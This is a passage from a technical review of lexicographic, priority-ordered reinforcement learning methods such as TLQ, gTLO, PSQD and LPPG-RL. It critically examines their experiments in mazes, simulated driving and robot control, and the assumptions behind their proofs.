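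Tercan and Prabhu left TLQ out of the maze plots because it "completely fails" in these mazes. Plotting it would have shown how often the agent reached the goal by luck. An ordinary weighted sum would also have been a useful comparison. In the endpoint maze, the safe route is the best policy for a weighted sum with a reward of 10 for the goal and the existing penalties for bad tiles, at a discount factor of 0.99. Ordinary Q-learning could then find that route with its usual convergence guarantee, so this maze is hard for TLQ but not for reinforcement learning in general.

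### Fruit Tree Navigation

The remaining experiment used Fruit Tree Navigation, an existing benchmark with six objectives. The agent starts at the root of a binary tree and goes left or right five times, ending at one of 32 fruits. Each fruit has random amounts of six nutrients. The user ranks the nutrients and sets a threshold for each except the last, and the agent has to find the fruit that best fits these preferences.

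Tercan and Prabhu compared cones with Δ set to 5, 10 and 20 degrees, plain half-space projection, and TLQ. A larger Δ gives the important objectives more protection. They trained each version for 40,000 episodes and averaged the results over three seeds. Success depended on the cone angle, and both half-space projection and TLQ failed to find the right fruit.

A random agent would find the right fruit about 3% of the time, so the best cone did much better than chance. But its average probability of success did not rise much above 0.6. With three seeds, this could mean that two runs solved the task and one failed, or that all three solved it some of the time. The designer would also have to find a good angle by trial and error.

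TLQ's failure in the tree is surprising because the faults seen in the maze should not arise there. Every episode ends after five choices, all rewards come at the end, and nothing is random. With accurate estimates and no discounting, TLQ would keep exactly the branches that lead to the best fruits on the first objective, then, among those fruits, the branches that lead to the best on the second, and so on.

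Discounting could explain the failure. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a fruit contains 6 units of a nutrient whose threshold is 5. The fruit's discounted value is 6 at the last choice, which meets the threshold, but only 3.9 at the root, which does not. Poor exploration or an unsuitable learning rate could also be responsible. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that TLQ may fail as the number of objectives increases, but this experiment did not vary that number.

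### A test by other researchers

*LPPG-RL* tests Tercan and Prabhu's projection algorithm on a navigation task with continuous movement. The agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of importance. After a million training steps with each of ten seeds, the agent had not learned to avoid the obstacle in the version with one goal. In the versions with two goals, it did not progress from the first goal to the second.

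*LPPG-RL* attributes the poor results with two goals to the difficulty of setting thresholds. Thresholds are easier to set in a small maze, where a designer can calculate the return of every sensible route. The test was part of a comparison with a competing method, and better thresholds might have changed the outcome. Still, the successes in the maze did not carry over to this larger task.

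## Neural-network versions with a fixed list of actions

The maze and the fruit tree are small enough for a table with an entry for every state and action. A table is impractical for a car in traffic, because the car's situation includes the speeds and positions of many other vehicles and hardly ever repeats exactly. Researchers have therefore replaced TLQ's tables with neural networks, which estimate values for new situations by generalising from similar ones.

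Most of these versions build on the deep Q-network (DQN). The network receives a description of the state and outputs one estimated value for each action, so the actions must form a fixed, finite list. The agent stores its experiences and trains the network on random samples of them. The training target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning, except that an older copy of the network estimates the value of the next state, which makes learning more stable.

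Training a network changes weights that affect many states at once, whereas updating a table changes one entry at a time. The network's estimates are therefore always somewhat wrong, and two actions whose true values are tied almost never receive equal estimates. Li and Czarnecki point out that a DQN may not converge to the true values and that its estimates are very inaccurate in practice.

### Why clipping biases a network

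The original TLQ clips values at the threshold during learning. With a network, clipping turns random errors into a systematic one. Li and Czarnecki show this for a safety objective that gives −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is −0.2 and the discount factor is 0.99. In a safe state, the clipped value of a safe action is exactly −0.2. If the network correctly estimates the next state's value as −0.2, discounting gives −0.198 and clipping returns the target to −0.2. Now suppose the estimate is 0.01 too high half the time and 0.01 too low the other half. An estimate of −0.19 still gives a target of −0.2, because clipping removes the excess, but an estimate of −0.21 gives −0.208. The average target is −0.204, so a safe action appears to miss the threshold.

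The network can underestimate the next state's value by at most (1 − 1/γ)τ before the target becomes too low. In the example, this margin is about 0.002. It shrinks towards zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so the problem is worst for agents that plan far ahead.

### Slack in simulated driving

Li and Czarnecki propose learning unclipped values and replacing the threshold with a slack. This gives a Q-learning version of lexicographic value iteration, which filters the actions by one objective at a time. The slack also removes one source of error, because overestimating every action in a state by the same amount doesn't change the differences between their values.

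The driving agent has nine actions, which control its speed and lane. Its four objectives, in order of importance, are:

1. Lane changes: a hand-written rule excludes impossible ones, such as moving left when there is no left lane.
2. Safety: a network learns from a reward of −1 for a collision, or when another vehicle is less than three seconds from a collision and getting closer.
3. Traffic rules: a network learns from penalties for failing to yield, hesitating when it has right of way, or staying in the wrong lane.
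4. Comfort and speed: a hand-written rule prefers to accelerate up to the speed limit and avoids extreme actions.

Keeping the objectives separate also helps exploration. When the agent explores to learn the traffic rules, it picks at random only from actions that the safety objective accepts. It can then reach the junction often enough to learn to yield there.

Li and Czarnecki trained the agent in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at the crossing of a major and a minor road with random traffic. They compared it with an ordinary DQN that maximised a weighted sum of the rewards. They also trained a version that estimates the danger from each of up to 32 surrounding vehicles separately and uses the lowest of these values. The table shows how often each agent broke a rule in 1,000 test episodes.

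| Agent | Collision | Failure to yield | Wrong lane for turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Slack, with separate estimates per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| The same agent on an unfamiliar ring road | 3.5% | 0.4% | – |

Separate estimates reduced the training needed for a good policy from 3 million steps to 500,000. Each step took almost twice as long to compute, so training was about three times faster overall.

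The comparison with the weighted sum is less clear than it looks from the numbers. Li and Czarnecki tried several weightings without much improvement, but concede that a good one may exist. The slack agents also had hand-written rules for two of the four objectives, which may account for part of their lead. The table covers one trained agent of each kind, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs.

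Even the best agent crashed in about one episode in 28, although safety was its most important learned objective. One possible reason is the safety slack, which Li and Czarnecki set to 0.2 during training and adjusted by hand before the tests. The penalty for a collision is 1, so a slack of 0.2 lets the agent choose, at every step, an action up to about 20 percentage points more likely to cause a collision than the safest one, ignoring near misses and discounting. Li and Czarnecki limit the total loss to the slack divided by 1 − γ, but with a discount factor γ of 0.99, that limit would equal the penalty for 20 collisions.

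Others have since applied deep versions of TLQ to similar problems. Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021), in *Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep version to drive among pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Lexicographic Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, applied the slack to action probabilities instead of values. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the designer need not match the slack to the scale of the rewards. But a probability does not directly measure how much the agent would lose by taking an action, so this slack does not by itself limit that loss.

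### One network for many thresholds

A slack suits a designer who wants to stay close to the best achievable result. Other designers need a fixed threshold but expect its level to change or do not yet know it. For instance, a manufacturer's quality requirements may differ between orders. Training a new agent for every threshold would be slow.

*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) trains one network for all thresholds by making them an input. Shared layers process the state and feed a separate branch for each objective. Each branch receives only the thresholds of the more important objectives, because these determine which actions remain available, so the first branch needs no threshold. The values are unclipped, and the agent applies the thresholds when it chooses an action.

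As in the original TLQ, each update considers only next actions that meet the thresholds of the more important objectives. If none do, the update uses the action that TLQ would choose. Some tabular versions of TLQ omit this restriction and still learn, but Dornheim found that omitting it severely harmed learning when one network had to cover many thresholds.

The main test was Deep Sea Treasure, with the screen image as the state. This time treasure is the first objective and travel time the second. The environment has ten Pareto-optimal outcomes, one for each treasure. With a treasure threshold of 20, for example, the agent should collect the treasure worth 24, which takes 13 moves. For each training episode, Dornheim drew a threshold at random from 100 values between 0.5 and 100. The table shows averages over ten runs of 250,000 steps.

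| Method | Pareto-optimal outcomes found | Share of its outcomes that were Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| gTLO | 98% | 99% |
| gTLO with a separate network per threshold | 98% | 98% |
| Earlier deep version of TLQ | 66% | 96% |
| Weighted sum | 20% | 100% |

The weighted sum found only the two extreme outcomes, since no weights make the other eight optimal. Both methods with separate networks had an advantage over gTLO, because Dornheim chose their ten thresholds using the known treasure values.

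gTLO's shared network learned faster than separate networks, but the final results were about the same. On average, gTLO first found all ten outcomes after 61,000 steps, compared with about 142,000 for the version with separate networks. Dornheim attributes the difference to sharing, although the separate-network version also left out the restriction on next actions. That version still found 98% of the outcomes, so neither sharing nor the restriction explains gTLO's lead over the earlier deep version of TLQ. Differences in network design or training settings may be responsible.

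This test avoids most of TLQ's known faults because the task is deterministic and the treasure arrives only at the end of the episode. Tabular TLQ solves it in about 75,000 steps if the designer supplies suitable thresholds. Dornheim's result shows that a network can learn the same behaviour from images, but it does not show that gTLO could solve the maze or Space Traders.

A second test simulated deep drawing, in which a stamp presses a metal sheet into a hollow form. At each of five steps, the agent chose one of seven forces for holding the sheet. The objectives were even wall thickness and low material use. Friction varied randomly between episodes, and the agent had no information about it before its first choice.

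Separate networks did better early in training, but gTLO overtook them after about 1,250 episodes. It also responded more consistently to changes in the threshold. The weighted sum again failed to find the intermediate compromises. The true set of best policies was unknown here, so Dornheim could compare the methods with one another but not count how many of those policies each one found.

### Strict priority in three environments

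Skalse and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their lexicographic Q-learning (LDQN) alongside their two policy-gradient methods, lexicographic actor-critic (LA2C) and lexicographic PPO (LPPO). All three had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second. The comparison included three methods for constrained problems, RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC, which worked with fixed limits on the cost. They ran each method ten times in each environment.

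**CartSafe.** The agent moves a cart to swing up a pole. It earns more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. Every method except VaR_AC learned a fairly safe policy. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as agents that ignored safety. LA2C and LPPO reduced the cost further but earned less reward. Plots of the final policies show that LDQN sometimes left the safe region, which isn't necessary for a high reward.

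**GridNav.** The agent crosses a large grid to a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and at each step it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward. The plots show that it mostly stayed near the start. LA2C and LPPO usually reached the goal and earned the most reward, and they were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.

**Intersection.** The agent drives a car through dense traffic. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Agents trained with each method collided about as often as one that acted at random, but learned to earn more reward. LA2C and RCPO did best among the methods that took safety into account.

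LDQN's result in GridNav may be correct under strict priority. A random move can push the agent onto an unsafe square on the way to the goal. If staying near the start is even slightly safer, the agent should stay there, however much reward it gives up. By that standard, LDQN did better than LA2C and LPPO. A designer who prefers the LA2C and LPPO results would accept some risk in exchange for reaching the goal, which is a reason to use a threshold.

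The size of the slack could also explain the result. In GridNav, Skalse and colleagues set it to 5% of the best estimated value. When the agent is in little danger, the best expected cost is close to zero, so the slack is too. If the best estimate is −0.1, for instance, the slack is 0.005. A network error of 0.01 could then exclude an equally safe action that leads towards the goal, and the reward has almost no influence on the choice. Tercan and Prabhu later wrote that earlier work had not used such a relative slack, but these experiments had.

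In CartSafe, the slack was only 0.1% of the best value. Skalse and colleagues also tried constant slacks from 0 to 1 there and found that performance changed fairly gradually with the slack. They did not repeat this test in GridNav, where it might have shown whether the slack kept the agent near the start.

They describe the outcome in Intersection as failing gracefully, because the agents still improved on the second objective when the first was too difficult. For a car, however, this means getting better at reaching the destination while crashing as often as a random driver, so a designer who puts safety first might prefer an agent that stops.

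Another CartSafe test compared the policy-gradient methods with versions that train on one objective after another. All reached a similar cost, and the order of training had only a modest effect on reward. The simultaneous updates covered by the methods' convergence theorem did not make a large difference, at least in this environment.

### What the agents optimise

None of these agents includes past reward in its state. They all estimate average future returns, which suits SER, but they compare those averages separately in each state. The table shows how this affects the three value-based methods.

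| Method | Rule for acceptable actions | Random events in the tests | Criterion in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Czarnecki | Within a slack of the best value | Traffic | An approximation of SER that ignores risks already taken |
| gTLO | Above a fixed threshold | Friction in deep drawing, none in Deep Sea Treasure | SER and ESR agree in Deep Sea Treasure; closer to ESR in deep drawing |
| LDQN | Within a small slack of the best value | Random moves in GridNav, traffic in Intersection | Close to strict priority, for which SER and ESR agree |

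Dornheim aims for SER, but in deep drawing the agent sees the effects of friction after its first choice and then applies the same threshold again. It therefore tries to reach the threshold in every episode, even when SER would allow a good result under low friction to offset a poor one under high friction. gTLO works only if the thresholded rewards are zero until the last step. Dornheim suggests extending it to other tasks with Geibel's approach, which adds past reward to the state.

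The convergence theorems for tables do not cover any of these networks, because the proofs require the error in every entry to shrink towards zero, and a network's errors may never do so. Skalse and colleagues' result for LPPO allows networks, but it requires two layers, and the networks in GridNav had no hidden layers.

### Where these methods stand

*LPPG-RL*, published in 2026, still describes the value-based methods, including those of Li and Czarnecki and of Zhang and colleagues, as limited to discrete actions. These methods must check every action against each objective in turn, which is impossible when an action can be any number in a range. Recent work on ranked objectives, including *LPPG-RL*, has moved towards methods without this limit.

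Recent work on the value-based approach has concentrated on the errors that average returns cause. Vamplew and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that a DQN's preferred action changes extremely often during training, and they expect this to worsen value function interference. One of the two remedies they suggest for ESR is to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, as Chouaki and colleagues' network does.

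The other remedy, credited to Cai and colleagues (2023), applies the utility to the accumulated reward after every step and gives the agent the change in utility as a single reward. If utility is −100 for totals below 10 and 0 otherwise, the agent receives 100 at the step that brings the total to 10. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus a constant, so the network can learn ESR values directly. This eliminates value function interference and may make errors at the threshold less harmful. However, the agent learns a policy for only one utility at a time, so the method lacks the flexibility that gTLO gives a designer who wants to change the threshold.

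## Continuous control

A robot arm has no fixed list of actions, because each joint can move to any position within a range. TLQ needs such a list because it filters actions both when it chooses one and in every update.

A designer could divide each joint's range into steps, but the number of actions would grow exponentially with the number of joints. With ten steps per joint, an arm with nine joints has a billion actions to check in every state, and a humanoid with 17 adjustable torques has 10¹⁷.

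Ordinary algorithms for continuous control avoid listing every action by training a second network to output a good one. One good action is not enough for TLQ, which uses the next objective to choose among all the acceptable actions. The set of acceptable actions can be very small. Suppose nine controls each range from −1 to 1, and an action is acceptable if it lies within 0.1 of the best one. An agent that tried actions at random would find an acceptable one about once in 150 billion attempts. Under strict priority, the set usually shrinks to a single action, since exact ties are rare when values vary smoothly.

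In some tasks, the agent can avoid the problem by choosing from fixed options. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives*, train a driving agent to pick a target speed and a sideways position this way, and a conventional planner works out the continuous path. Two numbers are enough to describe most of what a car does at a junction, but too few to describe the movement of nine joints.

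### Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list with a test the agent can apply to any proposed action. Its method, PSQD, uses a slack rather than a fixed threshold.

PSQD builds on soft Q-learning, which rewards the agent for varied behaviour as well as high return. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so an action worth 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as one worth 1. The agent therefore keeps using many good actions, which leaves it more options for meeting the less important objectives.

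For n subtasks in order of importance, the method works as follows:

1. Train a separate agent on each subtask, ignoring the others. Keep its Q-function and its recorded experience.
2. For each subtask i except the last, call an action acceptable if max_b Q_i(s, b) − Q_i(s, a) ≤ ε_i, where ε_i is the slack.
3. Set c_i(s, a) to 1 if the action is acceptable for subtask i and to 0 if it is not. Then combine the subtasks: Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln c_(n−1)(s, a) + Q_n(s, a).
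4. Retrain the less important subtasks one at a time, starting with the second. Each may use only the actions that all the more important subtasks accept.

The logarithm of 1 is 0, and PSQD treats the logarithm of 0 as minus infinity. Suppose two actions are acceptable for the first subtask and worth 1 and 2 on the second, while a third is unacceptable for the first but worth 50 on the second. The combined values are 1, 2 and minus infinity, so the agent never picks the third action. If the agent added the two Q-functions instead, the 50 could outweigh a serious loss on the first subtask.

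The agent can already act after step 3, without any training on the combined task. However, the second subtask's Q-function comes from an agent that was free to ignore the first subtask, so it may overestimate routes that are now closed. Step 4 corrects this with the update target

r_n + γ E[ log ∫ exp(Q_n(s′, b)) db ]

where the integral covers only the acceptable actions b in the next state. The log of the integral acts as a soft maximum. The agent can do this retraining from its recorded experience if it discards every record that contains a forbidden action.

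If one agent has learned to go left and another to go right, they may have no acceptable action in common. To avoid this, PSQD relearns the second subtask within the limits of the first before using the second to restrict the third, so the third always has some actions available.

To find acceptable actions, the agent samples candidates from the policies it has already learned for the more important subtasks, because these policies tend to propose actions that those subtasks accept. It rejects any candidate that fails a test and chooses among the rest with probabilities based on exp(Q_n). This importance sampling lets the agent avoid searching the nine-dimensional action space at random.

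PSQD still evaluates one action at a time, so it has the same weaknesses as the other methods that filter actions by a slack. Small losses can add up, and the method does not account for risks already taken.

### Navigation and robot-arm results

Rietz and colleagues first tested PSQD on a flat map where the agent has to reach the top without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. The first subtask gives a penalty of at least 10 for a collision, and the second penalizes every step outside the goal area by 5.

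Without retraining, the agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the U because it kept heading straight for the goal. After retraining, it drove out of the U and around it. Retraining on old records alone worked about as well as retraining with new experience, and both versions matched the returns of a conventional path planner.

They also compared PSQD with five alternatives, including the standard algorithms soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO with an added penalty for departing from the obstacle-avoiding policy. Only PSQD kept collisions at zero while it learned to reach the goal. Some alternatives reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle. One alternative used the same acceptability test as PSQD but subtracted 100 for a forbidden action instead of ruling it out, and it also failed to keep collisions at zero.

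The result depends on the slack. Rietz and colleagues tried eight values, with five seeds for each:

| Slack on obstacle avoidance | Obstacle avoidance | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Optimal | No improvement |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Near-optimal | Considerable improvement |
| 3.98, 10 or 100 | The agent drives through the obstacle | Optimal |

The largest workable slack is therefore at least 2.5 times but less than 16 times the smallest. A designer can narrow this range by looking at the Q-function in a few important states and choosing a slack that excludes actions known to be bad.

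The second test used a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm with nine continuous controls. The arm had to keep all its joints out of a block of space, with a penalty of 10 for each step inside it, and bring its hand to a target for a bonus of 100. PSQD avoided the block even before retraining, and retraining improved its returns considerably. An agent that added the two Q-functions moved straight through the block. The method can therefore work with nine controls, but the paper plots only average returns and gives no collision or success rates for the arm.

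### Is PSQD sensitive to scale?

*LPPG-RL* objects that PSQD can fail when the subtasks' Q-values differ in scale, and that it relies on a costly grid search.

The objection about scale applies to PSQD's slacks but not to how it combines subtasks. PSQD never adds the values of two subtasks together, because it reduces every subtask except the last to a yes or no. Rewards for reaching the goal can therefore be a thousand times larger than penalties for collisions without changing which actions are acceptable. But each slack is on the scale of its own Q-function. If a designer multiplied the obstacle penalties by ten and left the slack at 1.58, the effect would be roughly that of a slack of 0.16 on the old scale, a value at which the agent made no progress towards the goal. Rietz and colleagues list this dependence among their method's limitations.

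The paper describes importance sampling, not the grid search assumed in the objection. Sampling still requires the agent to evaluate many candidate actions for each decision. It can also miss the best action, in which case the agent underestimates the maximum in step 2 and accepts actions it should reject. It is hard to say how much this matters because *LPPG-RL* did not include PSQD in its experiments.

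### LPPG-RL in two-dimensional navigation

*LPPG-RL* projects policy gradients, so it doesn't need a list of actions. Its main experiments use the navigation tasks in which Tercan and Prabhu's method did poorly, where one or two goals are behind an obstacle. The map measures 10 × 10, and the agent can move up to 0.5 in each direction per step, for up to 100 steps.

The comparison covers the multiplier-based PPO of Skalse and colleagues and the hypercone projection of Tercan and Prabhu. The table shows mean returns and standard deviations over ten seeds after a million steps. The maximum score for staying on the map is 100, and an obstacle score of 0 means no collisions.

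| Task | Method | Map | Obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | Hypercone projection | 100 ± 0 | −19 ± 1 | 714 ± 52 | – |
| One goal | Multiplier-based PPO | 100 ± 0 | −20 ± 1 | 740 ± 13 | – |
| One goal | LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 ± 0 | −12 ± 17 | 704 ± 164 | – |
| One goal | LPPG-RL | 98 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 427 ± 58 | – |
| Two goals | Hypercone projection | 98 ± 4 | 0 ± 0 | 631 ± 66 | 246 ± 604 |
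| Two goals | Multiplier-based PPO | 100 ± 1 | −10 ± 8 | 753 ± 62 | 382 ± 612 |
| Two goals | LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 98 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 199 ± 391 | 604 ± 13 |
| Two goals | LPPG-RL | 96 ± 4 | 0 ± 1 | 587 ± 93 | 459 ± 71 |

LPPG-RL was the only method that completed every objective in both tasks. With the priorities of the two goals swapped, it again completed every objective and earned more reward from whichever goal came first. The multiplier-based PPO hit the obstacle in all three tasks. *LPPG-RL* attributes this to the PPO method's many hyperparameters, which sometimes need a separate grid search, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

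*LPPG-RL* aims for strict priority but does not count success that way. The most important objective is staying on the map, where the multiplier-based PPO scored about 100 in every task and LPPG-RL scored 96 to 98. Under strict priority, that difference alone would rank the multiplier method first. *LPPG-RL* attributes the lost points to leftover exploration and counts the objective as complete. A designer would probably agree, but this amounts to applying a threshold, since thresholds are meant to express such judgements.

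In the task with two goals, the version without subproblem exploration learned to reach the second goal but often missed the first. The half-space constraint forbids updates that lower a more important objective but does not require any that raise it, so an agent that always follows the last objective's gradient may never learn the third objective. *LPPG-RL* adds that the agent then gathers most of its experience near the less important goal, which makes its gradient estimates for the other goal unreliable. Subproblem exploration prevents this by regularly training on the more important objectives alone.

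### Projection speed

In the task with one goal, Dykstra's algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds to find an update direction, compared with 18.3 for the fastest of three general-purpose solvers. The 20-fold speed-up reported in *LPPG-RL* comes from this comparison. The advantage fell to about eightfold with ten goals and fourfold with 20. With 50 goals the two were about equally fast, and with 100 the general-purpose solver was slightly faster. All the solvers found practically the same directions, so the choice of solver affects only computing time. An agent that computes a new direction for every mini-batch does so about 156,000 times in a million steps. At the one-goal timings, Dykstra's algorithm saves around 45 minutes over those steps.

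### A humanoid with 17 controls

An appendix to *LPPG-RL* applies the method to Humanoid, a standard simulated robot in the MuJoCo physics engine. The objectives, in order, are to stay upright, move forward and use little force. After seven million steps with five seeds, the agent's reward for moving forward was 108, compared with 62 for ordinary PPO with the default weights. Its penalty for using force was 16, compared with 27 for PPO.

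However, ordinary PPO scored slightly higher than LPPG-RL on the most important objective, 571 against 543. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but the scores provide no evidence that the priority order protected the first objective. The robot earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, so both agents fell early, after about 114 and 109 steps of a standard episode that can last 1,000. LPPG-RL had improved its speed and economy long before it had learned to stay upright reliably.

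*LPPG-RL* also reports a higher average total reward, 624 compared with 620. These averages should equal the sums of the average separate scores, but those sums are 635 and 606. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, because both gaps are smaller than the standard deviations of the totals, which are 54 and 68.

### What the proofs assume and what was run

None of the convergence proofs covers the continuous experiments.

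| Method | The proof assumes | The experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| PSQD | Finitely many actions and exact updates | Two or nine continuous controls, with neural networks trained on samples |
| LPPG-RL | Smooth objectives, learning rates that shrink towards zero, and a critic that becomes far faster than the policy | Fixed learning rates, with the critic's rate twice the policy's in navigation and equal to it in Humanoid |
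| Hypercone projection | Smooth, concave objectives and exact gradients | A policy trained on estimated gradients |
| Multiplier-based PPO | Finitely many actions and a very wide two-layer critic | Continuous movement in two dimensions |

The gap may be partly repairable for PSQD. Its proof shows that the update in step 4 is a contraction, and the same argument works for a bounded range of actions, provided that the set of acceptable actions never becomes vanishingly small. If the set shrinks to a point, the integral is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The printed derivation also incorrectly splits the logarithm of a sum into a sum of logarithms, but the result stands because forbidden actions contribute nothing to the integral. The argument does not cover errors introduced by a neural network.

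The reward jumps when the agent enters a goal, but LPPG-RL's expected return can still vary smoothly because a policy that chooses its movements partly at random averages over such jumps. Smoothness is therefore a less serious problem than concavity, which already fails in Space Traders. With a fixed learning rate, noise also keeps moving the policy throughout training.

Noisy gradients also make the projection less reliable. With a half-space, the update can lie at exactly 90° to the estimated gradient of a protected objective, so a small error in that estimate is about as likely to make the update harmful as helpful. A cone with Δ = 10° protects against errors of up to 10°, but the error from a mini-batch of 64 steps may well be larger.

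### Ranking whole episodes by tests

Another way to avoid the list is to apply the thresholds to complete episodes and leave the choice of actions to an ordinary algorithm. Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, do this with pass-fail tests, such as whether a walking robot reached a speed of 8. They also use "indicative" tests, which return a number, such as the speed itself. To compare two episodes, their method goes through these rules until one of them decides:

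1. If both episodes pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. The episode that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass equally many, the hardest test on which they differ decides. The hardest test is the one that past episodes have passed least often.
4. If they pass the same tests, the indicative tests decide, starting with the one that training has improved least.

A neural network learns to score episodes in line with these comparisons, and a second network divides each score among the episode's steps. SAC then uses these per-step scores as its reward.

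Yu and colleagues' method uses a thresholded lexicographic ranking, but the ranking does not follow the designer's order of priorities. It places a drive that fails the safety test but passes the speed and comfort tests above one that passes only the safety test, because the unsafe drive passes more tests. A designer could bring the ranking close to the thresholded order under ESR by replacing rules 2 and 3 with a fixed order of tests, but this would still not determine how to compare gambles.

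On a running task from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots, the targets were 0.9 for uprightness, 1.2 for height and 8 for speed. SAC with the suite's own reward achieved 0.97, 1.12 and 6.80, so its robot ran below the target height. The two versions of the test-driven method met the uprightness and height targets, with heights of 1.30 and 1.26, but reached speeds of only 6.78 and 6.45. In another experiment, raising the uprightness target from 0.9 to 0.99 reduced the speed from 7.34 to 5.55. Without a fixed order of priority, the designer cannot specify which target the agent should sacrifice when it can't meet them all.

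Yu and colleagues prove that training brings the policy closer to passing every test if episodes closer to passing always receive higher scores. However, they call their ranking a heuristic and do not show that it meets this condition.

### Robots and recorded data in 2026

Recent work on robots uses priorities, mostly without TLQ's thresholds. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) uses planning rather than learning to control a mobile robot that has an arm. It optimises the robot's tasks in order, adding a constraint at each stage to protect the earlier tasks. *PROMO* (2026) trains four-legged robots whose operator can change the balance between following commands, stability and efficiency after training. The operator sets preferences among these goals rather than a threshold for each.

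*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a thresholded order. Its agent learns only from recorded data, which suits machines that would be dangerous to train by trial and error. The designer ranks several safety costs and sets a limit for each, and the agent maximises reward within those limits.

The agent uses the recorded data in place of the missing list. It learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(−βA), where A is how much the action's cost exceeds the usual cost in that state. With β = 1, an action whose cost is 1 below usual gets a weight of 2.7, and one whose cost is 1 above usual gets 0.37. A second phase trains the same network to favour high reward, with a Lagrange multiplier as a penalty on cost. On recorded data from simulated driving and robot tasks, Yang and colleagues report fewer safety violations and better performance than other methods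 for constrained problems.

They also prove a bound on how much data the method needs, assuming the data cover everything the learned policy might do. If costs and rewards are at most 1 and coverage is perfect, the bound is of order T⁴dL/ε², where T is 1/(1 − γ), γ is the discount factor, d is the number of network parameters, L is the number of layers and ε is the permitted error. For a discount factor of 0.99, 10,000 parameters, three layers and a permitted error of 1, that is about 3 × 10¹² recorded steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

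The proof covers safety for the policy at the end of the first phase and reward for the policy at the end of the second. No theorem limits the cost of the final policy. Yang and colleagues assume that the multiplier will keep the network safe while it learns to earn more reward. But in the version with one cost, the multiplier can depend on the cost of episodes sampled from the recorded data, which reflects the safety of the original policy rather than the new one.
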